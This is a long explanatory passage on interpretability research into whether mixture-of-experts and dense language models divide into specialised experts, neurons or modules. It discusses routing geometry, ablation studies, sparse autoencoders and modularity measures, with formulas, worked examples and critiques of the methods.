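Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain both specialisation and its absence by the geometry of the hidden states. If each hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, then tokens that the model represents similarly lie close together. Their Proposition 1 limits how differently the router can score two tokens with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ:

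‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

P is the router's weight matrix, so the left side is the distance between the two tokens' router scores. Π keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The first term on the right is the distance between the tokens in those directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch it. The second term covers the remaining directions and is small when the hidden states hardly vary there. Two tokens that lie close together must therefore get similar scores and will tend to go to the same experts.

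Medical and legal texts can share experts even if the model represents them quite differently. For example, a router that ignored the second number of a hidden state would give (2, 1) and (2, 9) identical scores. If the two kinds of text do use different experts, that division already exists in the hidden states that reach the router.

Proposition 2 is the formal version of their argument that load balancing trains the router to ignore whatever all the tokens share. It writes each hidden state as

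hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ,

where μ is common to all the tokens and ξᵢ is particular to one. A router that comes close to perfect balance must turn μ into nearly the same number for every expert. Adding 3 to all the scores, for example, changes neither their order nor the experts' shares, so μ no longer affects the choice. The proof uses a simplified penalty and assumes small scores. Since real training also rewards prediction, the effect should be only partial. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states within a text became more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's scores did not, which fits the proposition.

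Texts from different collections used different experts in these experiments. Pages of mathematics resembled one another more than they resembled general web pages, both in their hidden states and in the experts they used. Within a collection, the choice of experts was hard to relate to content. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick examined which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80 per cent of the work.

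Two different writers' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60 per cent of these experts. One writer's solutions to two different problems shared at least as many, and one writer's repeated attempts at the same problem shared far more. Which experts were used apparently depended as much on how a model writes as on which problem it was solving. All the texts were mathematical, so the result doesn't rule out a broad difference between the experts used for mathematics and those used for medicine.

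The choice of experts also depended on whether the model was reading or writing. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, the model used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts diverged as it wrote its answer to the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10 per cent, but raised it much more once the text included an answer. A count based on short questions can therefore miss differences that appear in long answers, which is another reason to be cautious about the standing committee.

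Experts can overlap without being interchangeable. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, compared the hidden states that different experts received in six models. Inputs to two different experts differed about as much as inputs to the same expert, so the experts' inputs did not form clearly separate groups. Yet the experts chosen for each token suited it better than other sets with a similar workload. When Tian and colleagues described a token using only the directions typical of each set's inputs, the unexplained part was usually 1.3 times as large for the other sets as for the chosen one.

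### Switching off Mixtral's experts

Removing experts can reveal differences that a count misses. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each of Mixtral's 256 experts contributed to three kinds of task: adding, subtracting and multiplying large numbers, recognising which of five languages a sentence was in, and naming the capitals of 20 countries.

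Removing one expert at a time can be misleading. If either of two experts can do a job alone, removing just one changes nothing, so both look useless. Dixit and colleagues therefore removed many different combinations of experts and estimated each expert's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average improvement when an expert joins a group of others, taken over all the orders in which the group could form. In the example, the first of the two experts to join brings the whole improvement and the second adds nothing, so each is credited with half.

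In the first six layers, the same experts tended to matter for all the tasks. In the later layers, addition and multiplication still depended on similar experts, but naming capitals depended on quite different ones. Arithmetic relied most on the middle layers, while naming capitals relied on the first and last layers and hardly used the middle. Jiang and colleagues had seen almost no pattern by subject in this same model.

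One expert in an early layer was important for everything. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. Dixit and colleagues also removed experts in order of their contribution to arithmetic and tested the model on school maths problems, of which it normally solved about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 least important experts reduced accuracy by 14 per cent, about as much as removing only the most important one. Without the 40 most important, the model solved none of the problems.

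This is better evidence of specialisation than any count, but it covers three narrow tasks with very different answers: a number, a language name and a city name. Recognising French is also very different from knowing a subject such as medicine. Some of the experts that matter most for arithmetic are in the shared early layers, so removing them would probably damage much more than arithmetic.

### Being chosen and being needed

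Counting how often an expert runs on a text can show that it is irrelevant, since an expert that never runs contributes nothing, but not that it is important. An expert that runs often may contribute only a small share of the output, repeat what another expert adds, or be replaceable by one that would do just as well. Mixtral's router used its experts almost evenly, yet in one early layer a single expert mattered more than the other seven combined.

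The concentration of neurons tied to a domain in an expert is also only loosely related to how often the router selects that expert for the domain. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports correlations of 0.16 to 0.38 between the two.

Researchers also choose the categories before they count how often each expert runs. Jiang and colleagues used the sources of the Pile, Wang, Xu and colleagues used groups of exam subjects, and Hu and colleagues included emotion in a comedy script among their "domains". A model may divide text in ways that match none of these categories. Suppose an expert handles quantities with units, and runs for 30 per cent of the tokens in drug charts and recipes but only 5 per cent of those in contracts. Researchers who compared only medicine and law would find it six times as active in medicine and might call it a medical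 expert, even though it is just as active in cookery.

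## If experts do not hold subjects, what do they do?

Researchers have to look at something finer than a text's subject to find the jobs experts do, such as handling quantities with units. Four studies from 2026 used individual neurons or patterns in the hidden state.

### More features than neurons

A neuron is one of the numbers that an expert computes on the way to its output. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 of them. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

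The usual explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. A feature is a pattern in a network's numbers that stands for one recognisable thing, such as a spice or a court case. A model needs more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the patterns overlap. In a toy case, three features can share two numbers:

| Feature | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Spice | (1, 0) |
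| Court | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Diode | (−0.5, −0.87) |

To read a feature, the network multiplies its pattern by the hidden state, position by position, and adds up the products. If the text mentions only a spice, the hidden state is (1, 0). The reading for spice is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which the network can treat as absent. If a court and a diode occur together, their patterns add up to (−1, 0), and each has a reading of only 0.5. If all three occur, their patterns cancel out. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. The first number in the hidden state changes with all three features, so it doesn't represent any single one.

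A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to pull such patterns apart. It turns a hidden state h into a long list of feature strengths z, keeps only the largest few, and rebuilds the hidden state from them:

z = TopK(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Vz + b

W and V are tables of weights, b and c are lists of adjustable numbers, and TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero. Training lowers ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared difference between the original and the copy. Because only a few entries can describe each token, each entry tends to stand for one thing. For OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues trained autoencoders that turned 2,048 numbers into 32,768 features, with at most 32 active per token. A language model can then read passages in which a feature is strong and write a short description of that feature.

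These features are approximations. In OLMoE's last layer, the copies missed 22 per cent of the variation in the original hidden states. An autoencoder can also split one feature into several.

### Cleaner neurons and narrow tasks

If each expert processes only some of the text, each of its neurons may represent fewer concepts. Herbst and colleagues tested this on 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, code, ordinary text and LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific papers. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. They picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between the examples and the other tokens, then trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from those neurons alone. If the classifier succeeds when k is 1, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that concept.

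They scored the classifiers with a common measure,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the fraction of the classifier's "yes" answers that are right and R is the fraction of true examples that it finds. With a single neuron, the experts often came close to their best score, while dense models usually needed more neurons. OLMoE did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many weights per token. Sparser routing also went with cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

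The dense models had a harder test, however. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and any expert, so a good neuron could come from any of 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B but from only one feed-forward block per layer in a dense model. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. The size of the experts' advantage is therefore uncertain.

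Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. They found the 20 passages in which each expert changed the hidden state most, measured by its share multiplied by the size of its output. They gave a language model these passages, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and had it describe the expert's job in a sentence. According to these labels, one expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and another in an early layer handles chemical suffixes such as "-amine". In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert near the end of the model responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks, and that neither whole subjects nor individual tokens describe them well.

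They checked the labels in several ways, but some of the checks are weaker than they look. In one test, they had a language model write new sentences to fit the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In a sentence about the elephant in the room, for example, the expert being tested should run at "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases the expert ranked among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so almost any expert that ran and helped at all would have ranked that high. On sentences written for other experts, the expert didn't run in 80 per cent of cases, but with even routing any expert would not run on 87.5 per cent of tokens anyway.

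They also sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into groups of similar tokens and measured how much the tokens each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10, as we would expect if they do narrow tasks. Some of that difference would appear anyway, because broad groups average out distinctions that fine groups preserve.

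### Unrelated jobs in one expert

An expert that does one narrow job may also do several others. A layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, and text contains far more than 32 kinds of content, so each expert has to handle many. Lasy and colleagues asked whether the kinds that one expert handles are related, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures are, or unrelated.

They looked for the features that lead the router to choose an expert. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert runs if its score is higher than the fourth-highest score among the others. The difference between the two scores is its margin, m. For each feature f, they estimated how much it adds to that margin:

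c = z_f (d_f · ∇m)

Here z_f is the feature's strength, d_f is its pattern in the hidden state, and ∇m lists how much the margin would change with each number in the hidden state. For each expert, they kept the 20 features that added the most to the margin when the expert ran, compared with when it didn't. A language model described the features, and software grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

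An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer. Lasy and colleagues argue that if each expert held a single domain, its features would fall into one cluster. Twenty features scattered at random over 50 equal clusters would occupy 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6, on average. Each expert's features were therefore more closely related than a random set, but they still covered many different things.

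One expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b activates for words about injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister", but also for scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another activates for spices and for certain instructions in C programs.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for such mixtures. The first is that combining unrelated subjects reduces interference, the problem with the court and the diode in the toy case. Spices and C instructions rarely occur together, so an expert can hold a separate procedure for each and seldom needs both at once. Two medical features would interfere with each other more often. The second explanation is load balancing over small batches, which spreads each subject across all the experts and gives each expert pieces of many subjects. OLMoE was trained on batches of four million tokens, so this explanation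 fits it only if the software balanced smaller portions of each batch. OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss.

The benchmark of 1 is strict. Even with only 50 clusters for all kinds of text, a purely medical expert could still have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospital paperwork. Each feature was also assigned to at most one expert, although gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per token and a medical feature could help select all four. Both choices could make the experts look more mixed than they are.

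Lasy and colleagues also tested how well their descriptions predicted when an expert would run. A language model read each description and judged whether each of 100 passages contained tokens that the router had sent to the expert, as 15 of them did. On OLMoE, descriptions based on 45 features per expert had an F1 score of 0.60, while single-sentence labels made by Herbst's method scored 0.31. For 19 per cent of the experts, the single sentence was so narrow that it scored zero.

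Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but in an easier test with ten positive and ten negative passages. Answering "yes" every time scores 0.67 in that test and only 0.26 in the one with 100 passages. Their positive passages were also ones in which the expert had an especially strong effect. Closing brackets may therefore be the most striking thing an OLMoE expert does but only a small part of what it does overall.

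Clean neurons are compatible with mixed experts. An expert could have one neuron for spices and another for diodes, each responding to nothing else.

### What experts add to the output

Because an expert can run often and add little, Zhuo and colleagues measured its contributions directly, using layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with more than a million features on the combined output of the experts in each layer. That output is a weighted sum, and the autoencoder detects features by multiplying and adding, so the strength of an active feature i splits exactly into contributions from the experts that ran:

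fᵢ = Σ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

Here uⱼ is the output of expert j, gⱼ is the share the router gives it, wᵢ is the list of weights that detects the feature, and bᵢ is a constant. If one expert adds 3 to a feature, another adds 1 and the rest add nothing, their shares are 75 and 25 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues averaged such shares over 1.5 billion tokens and said an expert dominated a feature if it supplied at least 20 per cent of it. An even split among 128 experts would give each less than 1 per cent.

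One or two experts dominated 90 per cent of the features in layer 4, 85 per cent in layer 30 and 93 per cent in layer 46. For a single token in layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51 per cent of it on average, more than twice the router's largest average share. The experts' sets of features overlapped little. On average, about half of the features an expert dominated had no other dominant expert.

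Some of this concentration may come from the method. An autoencoder with a million features can devote many of them to outputs that only one expert produces, whether or not those outputs have anything in common. The feature descriptions are better evidence of coherence. Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 features per expert in layer 30, condense the most frequent words in each expert's descriptions into a label of at most nine words, and sort the 128 labels into domains.

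| Domain | Experts | One of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 28 | Java and Android programming |
| Text form | 21 | punctuation and text formatting |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 | coordinate and Euclidean geometry |
| Applied science | 18 | medical anatomy and physiology terminology |
| Language | 8 | idioms and figurative comparisons |
| Culture and recreation | 7 | Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics |
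| Entities and identifiers | 7 | numeric strings and identifiers |
| Commerce | 5 | monetary amounts and pricing calculations |
| Safety and advice | 5 | food recipes and ingredient descriptions |
| Society and law | 5 | legal documents and proceedings |
| Time and place | 4 | physical geography and weather |

Experts in the same domain mostly covered different subfields. GPT-5.5 judged that 87 per cent of the sampled features of the Java expert were about Java, compared with 2 per cent of features drawn from the other experts. The figures were 78 and 2 per cent for the geometry expert, and 59 and 7 per cent for an expert on arithmetic and polynomials. When two experts shared a noticeable number of features, they nearly always belonged to the same domain. More than a quarter of the experts, those for text form, language and identifiers, had no subject.

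### Do these findings conflict?

Lasy and colleagues describe experts as bundles of unrelated features, while Zhuo and colleagues describe them as specialists in subjects such as Java or geometry. Both measurements could be right about the same expert. Suppose the router sends an expert some tokens about Java and others about spices, and the expert changes the hidden state a great deal for Java but very little for spices. Lasy and colleagues would find the expert mixed, because features of both kinds predict that it will run. Zhuo and colleagues would mostly find features about Java, because those are what the expert adds to the hidden state.

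The models differ too. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, four times as many as gpt-oss-20b and twice as many as OLMoE, so each expert covers less. Lasy and colleagues counted clusters near the end of their two models, while Zhuo and colleagues labelled experts about two-thirds of the way through theirs.

Labelling probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. An expert can have a clear main theme and still fall far short of Lasy's standard. It would occupy eleven clusters, for example, if eight or nine of its 20 features fell in one cluster and the others were scattered at random. By the same arithmetic, an expert as focused as the one for Java would occupy about four.

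Nine-word labels have the opposite bias, since they tend to hide mixtures of topics. Zhuo and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to concentrate on the most frequent words and to drop minor themes that did not fit. Even so, at least ten of the 128 labels combine largely unrelated topics. One expert is labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", another "Python competitive programming and Star Wars", and a third combines mechanical engineering with the shapes of plants. Lasy and colleagues describe the same kind of mixture.

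The 87 per cent for Java is also a share of features rather than of the tokens the expert processes. An even split would give each expert in this model 6.25 per cent of the tokens. Java probably makes up less of the text than that, so the Java expert may mostly process tokens unrelated to Java.

To settle this, researchers would need to apply both methods to the same layers of the same model, using the same feature descriptions and clusters. They could then compare the features that cause the router to choose each expert with the features that expert adds. Repeating this on models that differ only in their number of experts would show whether having 128 experts is alone enough to produce a tidier division.

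Removing an expert would be more informative about separability. Zhuo and colleagues predict that removal should mainly affect the features the expert dominates. If removing the Java expert damaged predictions about Java and hardly anything else, it wouldn't matter much that spices also activate it. If predictions about recipes also got worse, the label "Java expert" would be misleading.

### Neurons across expert boundaries

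*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* sets aside the boundaries between experts and ranks individual neurons. The importance of a neuron for a set of texts is

I = √(Σ (p · a)²) · ‖w‖,

where a is the neuron's activity for a token, p is the router's share for its expert, and ‖w‖ is the size of the pattern that the neuron adds to the expert's output. The sum runs over all the tokens in the texts. A neuron scores highly if it is often very active in experts to which the router gives large shares.

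The study covers six models and five domains of text: code, mathematics, medicine, everyday conversation and Chinese. In each layer, the researchers took the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for each domain (6,144 of 98,304 in Qwen3-30B-A3B). Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of their top neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent, and random sets would share about 6 per cent. All six models therefore show a division by domain at the level of neurons.

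Part of that division is by text format. The researchers treated exam questions and free text as separate domains even when both were medical. In five of the six models, the two medical sets shared only 41 to 52 per cent of their top neurons. A hospital that used exam questions to find medical neurons could therefore miss many of those that matter for discharge letters.

Differences in vocabulary explain only a small part of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap. Measuring importance only on the few tokens that occurred in every sample left 74 to 91 per cent of the gap in place. The same common token therefore engages different neurons in a medical text than in a program.

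The neurons for a domain are concentrated in some experts but not confined to them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 13 experts with the most top neurons for a domain held 67 per cent of them, and the rest were spread across the other 115 experts. Only 38 per cent of a domain's top neurons were exclusive to it. This helps explain why counts of routing choices can show that some experts are used more for a subject without showing clear boundaries.

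The researchers also switched off the top 10 per cent of neurons for one domain at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on a standard programming test fell from 87 per cent to zero without its code neurons. Removing either set of mathematics neurons cut its score on school maths problems from 76 per cent to zero. When the researchers removed a random 10 per cent instead, none of the six models lost more than 16 points on any test. So the ranking finds neurons that are necessary for a domain. But the researchers tested each altered model only in the domain whose neurons they had removed. Many top neurons also rank highly in other domains, so other abilities may have suffered badly too.

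### The parts behind one subject

Even if every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B had a label as accurate as the one for Java, a hospital that wanted to run the medical part of the model by itself, or remove it, would have to deal with several experts in a single layer. In layer 30, six of the labels that Zhuo and colleagues list are medical or biomedical. These labels distinguish anatomy from treatment, symptoms from genetics, and research terms from general biology. A seventh expert's label combines musculoskeletal fitness with algorithms.

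A programmer who wanted only the part of the model for computing would need 28 experts in that layer, and more than 1,300 in the whole model if the other layers were similar. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* leads to a comparable number by a different method. On average, 16 per cent of the experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B hold more than their expected share of a domain's exclusive neurons. That is about 21 experts per layer, or nearly 1,000 across all 48 layers.

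Unless developers train a model to divide its experts by domain, it comes with no list of which experts it uses for each domain. Expert 92 in layer 30 has no special connection to expert 92 in layer 31, so someone would have to label each layer separately. Zhuo and colleagues trained their autoencoder for each layer on about 3.2 billion tokens.

The list could also go out of date. In OLMoE, neurons' importance rankings from early and late in the main phase of training had a correlation of only 0.34, where 1 would mean no change in order. The rankings changed much less after that phase, but they did still change. In another model, Instella, the rankings before and after the first round of instruction training had a correlation of about 0.85. Later rounds hardly changed the rankings.

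Even with a complete and current list, the hospital would not have a medical service. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 21 or so experts per layer that favour a domain receive only 40 per cent of the router's choices on text from that domain, and they still receive 14 per cent on text from another. Running them alone would leave out most of the experts that the router would have chosen for a prescription, and removing them would take away some that it uses for contracts and computer programs.

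Checking a dose also takes arithmetic, so the drug checker may well need the expert in layer 30 labeled "unit conversions, sports statistics, and logic puzzles".

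## Do networks without built-in experts divide into parts by themselves?

Engineers set the boundaries between experts before training starts, and the neurons for code or medicine follow those boundaries only loosely. Better boundaries might form during training. A dense model has no built-in experts, so any separate parts in it must have formed this way. Developers who found such parts could test or remove them without building a mixture-of-experts model.

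### What counts as modular

Researchers call a network modular for at least three reasons. Its neurons may form clusters, with strong connections within each cluster and weak ones between clusters. Different groups of neurons may respond to different inputs. Or a group may be necessary for only one ability, so that removing it destroys that ability and leaves the others intact. The hospital would need this third kind of modularity to remove the network's ability to translate letters while keeping its ability to check prescriptions.

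A network can be modular in one of these senses but not the others. Suppose two clusters of neurons have hardly any connections between them, but each does half the work of translating and half the work of checking drugs. The wiring is modular, yet removing either cluster damages both jobs. If instead each job has its own neurons scattered all over the network, removing one job's neurons leaves the other job intact, even though the wiring has no clusters. And neurons that respond only to drug names may be unnecessary for checking drugs, because other neurons can do the same work.

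### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for clusters in image classifiers. Software divided each network's neurons into 12 groups, and the researchers scored the division by

n-cut = Σ Wᵢ / Vᵢ,

where Vᵢ is the total strength of the connections of all the neurons in group i and Wᵢ is the part of it that leads to other groups. A group with a total of 10, of which 2 leads elsewhere, adds 0.2 to the score. Before training, their simplest networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 out of a possible 12, so about 86 per cent of a typical group's connection strength led out of the group.

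Uneven weights can form clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Training usually made the networks more clustered. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were often more clustered than all 50 copies. Several large, published image classifiers were more clustered than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies.

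Other networks showed no such effect. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of this study, reports that five of ten networks trained on small colour photographs were less clustered than all 320 of their shuffled copies. It describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan and colleagues also tried a task that is easy to divide. The network saw two handwritten digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could have read each digit with a separate group of neurons. Compared with their shuffled copies, these networks clustered better than networks that saw two images of the same digit, but their absolute clustering scores were no better. Penalizing poor clustering during training increased clustering more reliably and reduced a small network's accuracy only slightly.

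The score depends only on the weights, not on what the neurons do. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines a vision transformer (an image model built from attention layers) after pruning, which removes many of its weights. Pruning made the model's weights more modular but did not make its computation more modular.

### How little contact specialists can bear

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman built networks from two modules of 25 neurons each and controlled the wiring between them. Each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to identify one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The modules need to exchange only whether their digits are odd or even, so the task seems ideal for specialists.

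They measured the separation in the wiring by

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p),

where p is the fraction of the possible connections between the modules that exist. With all of them in place, Q is 0. With a tenth of them it is 0.41, and with a hundredth it is 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5. To measure specialisation, they tested how well each digit could be read from a module's activity, how much that reading suffered without the module, and how much the activity changed when only the other digit did.

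Even when Q was above 0.4, the modules specialised only weakly. An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons and slightly different measures. On two of its three measures, specialisation began to rise only when the modules shared fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction, or 1 per cent.

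In the 2025 experiments, the modules specialised more when they had fewer neurons and fewer connections between them. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules began to specialise when a single module was too small to recognise both digits. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because a module that recognised one digit could then predict the other. The experts in a language model's layer resemble the modules that received both digits, because each expert the router selects receives the whole hidden state.

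Specialisation could also change while the network was running. It dropped as soon as well-connected modules exchanged information, and kept falling if the images were noisy. Testing a module before that exchange would have given a misleading picture of what it did afterwards.

These networks are tiny, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that richer tasks might lead to specialization. But *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes a similar failure in a task that required remembering two independent things. The networks mixed the two until the researchers also trained two groups of neurons not to carry the same information.

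### Giving every rule its own module

Perhaps a network needs something like a router, and two modules with a few connections between them are the wrong design. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, each rule was a different weighted sum of two numbers, and the network received the numbers and a label for the rule. Each modular network had exactly as many modules as its task had rules.

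Networks in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule did best in most comparisons. Networks that had to learn the assignment beat undivided networks only by a small margin. Some of their modules went nearly unused while others handled several rules, which the researchers called collapse. One of their scores for it is

C = 1 − R · min p(m),

where R is the number of modules and p(m) is the share of the work that module m does. With four equally busy modules, C is 0. If one of them never runs, C is 1. Collapse got worse as the number of rules grew, and so did specialisation. Both problems persisted even when the choice of module could depend only on the rule's label.

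In Google's translation experiment, by contrast, a fixed assignment of experts to tasks gave the worst results. But languages have a lot in common, whereas Mittal and colleagues drew their rules at random. A fixed assignment probably helps most when learning one task does little to help with the others.

Separate wiring, and even separate modules, therefore do not guarantee separate functions, and ordinary training only weakly encourages separation of structure or function. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) proposes strengthening this tendency by making modules compete, an idea that dates back to the mixtures of experts of 1991.

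### Two adders where one would do

A network can also separate its functions without any clusters or modules. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for parts made of individual weights. They trained a network, froze it, and then trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The training rewarded good results on one subtask and penalised every weight kept, so the remaining weights were roughly those the subtask needed.

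Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, depending on a signal. The two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers but fewer in between, which suggests some tendency to give different functions different weights. They doubted that the separation was enough to keep the operations from interfering with each other.

In another experiment, each network had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A network could have used one adder for both sums, especially the simplest network, which received the two pairs one at a time. The researchers then removed the weights needed for one sum and tested the network on both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the simplest network.

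| Weights removed | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Those for a + b | 20 | 94 |
| Those for c + d | 92 | 21 |

By the removal test, this is close to a success, and a recurrent network did even better. But it worked because the network had learned addition twice. A programmer would write one adder and call it from two places, as Parnas's modules all call the one that stores the lines. To remove addition from this network, or fix a mistake in how it adds, someone would have to find both copies.

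Csordás and colleagues think that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to both move the numbers to where they are added and add them. Subtasks shared weights mainly when they had the same inputs and outputs, and less because their operations were similar. So a general model might store the same piece of medical knowledge in several places and use a different copy depending on where in a text the question comes up, but these experiments are too small to show that it does.

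The researchers also found weights in image classifiers that mattered for only one category. Removing the ones for airplanes made the network worse at recognizing airplanes and hardly affected the other categories. The network then mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which people also tend to photograph against blue backgrounds.

Pressure to use fewer or smaller weights does not reliably produce such specialists. Dixit and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 200 neurons in the middle layer. Removing the 40 most important neurons from an ordinary network reduced its accuracy from over 90 per cent to 50 per cent. In a network trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 did not reduce it at all. The penalty had made the network rely on a few neurons, but many of these helped to recognise several digits. Limited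 resources did produce specialists in Béna and Goodman's networks, because they restricted what each module could do and what information it could get from the other.

### Hidden experts in dense language models

Dense language models have a clear division of labour among their neurons. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied T5, an early Google model whose feed-forward blocks set negative neuron outputs to zero. In a version with 700 million weights, 90 per cent of inputs activated less than 5 per cent of these neurons. The researchers grouped neurons that were often active together into experts of 32 neurons each, without changing any weights, and trained a small router to predict which experts each token would need. The converted models kept over 95 per cent of their performance while using 10 to 30 per cent of their feed-forward weights for each input.

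That saves computation, but the neurons left out for one input may be essential for the next, so nobody could delete them. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) then examined what the groups do across 576 narrow functions, such as telling apart two senses of a word, recognising correct facts, and classifying sentences. Neurons good at the same kind of function tended to be in the same experts. In T5, 21 per cent of the experts held more neurons for facts than chance would explain, compared with 6 per cent of randomly formed groups.

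The researchers then added noise to the experts that best predicted the answers in four classification tasks. Disturbing about 3 per cent of the model's experts reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, both in those tasks and in five others that had not been used to choose the experts. The disturbed experts were therefore important for classification in general, and the test doesn't show that the model's ability to handle word senses or facts would have survived.

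These groups formed early. Their ranking by function became fairly stable after about 15 per cent of training, while the ranking of single neurons took about 75 per cent. Averaging over many neurons makes any group look steadier, but this does not fully explain the difference, because random groups took longer to settle. Developers who want a different division may therefore have to intervene near the start of training.

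Languages separate best. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that switching off the 2 per cent of neurons most specific to a language does about 94 per cent of the maximum damage that removing such neurons can do to that language. The damage was greater in larger models. Prediction error rose by 1.82 in a model with 1.5 billion weights, which means the probability of the correct token was divided by about 6. In a model with 7 billion weights, it rose by 3.37, which means dividing that probability by 29. Although these neurons serve separate functions, they are scattered among the others and not wired separately.

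The paper distinguishes languages from academic subjects. Even code is hard to isolate, because the neurons used for code are also used for mathematical reasoning. If a hospital removed programming from its model, the model might no longer be able to calculate doses.

What counts as a part can also depend on the method. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of a small Qwen model into groups, but the researchers choose how many. With ten groups, one is for "Algorithmic Programming", but with 20 it splits into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. To tell whether either division is correct, someone would have to remove a group and measure the effects.

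Neurons may be the wrong unit for finding a network's parts. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that functions can separate at another level of description. It tests each proposed division by removing a part and measuring the damage to other functions as well as the intended one. If superposition spreads each feature over many neurons, a network could have separable functions that can't be identified by listing neurons.

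### Paying for simpler wiring

The most drastic remedy is to remove nearly all the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, since nearly all their weights are nonzero.

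The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, single or double. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another detects its type, and an attention layer copies the type to the end of the quoted text. But these components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their wiring may serve other purposes. Deleting a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, but this doesn't show how much other tasks would suffer.

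Understanding a circuit helped the researchers find its limits. One model closed nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in similarly capable dense models. A hospital would want to know about such a limit in its drug checker before a patient with an unusually long list of medicines arrived.

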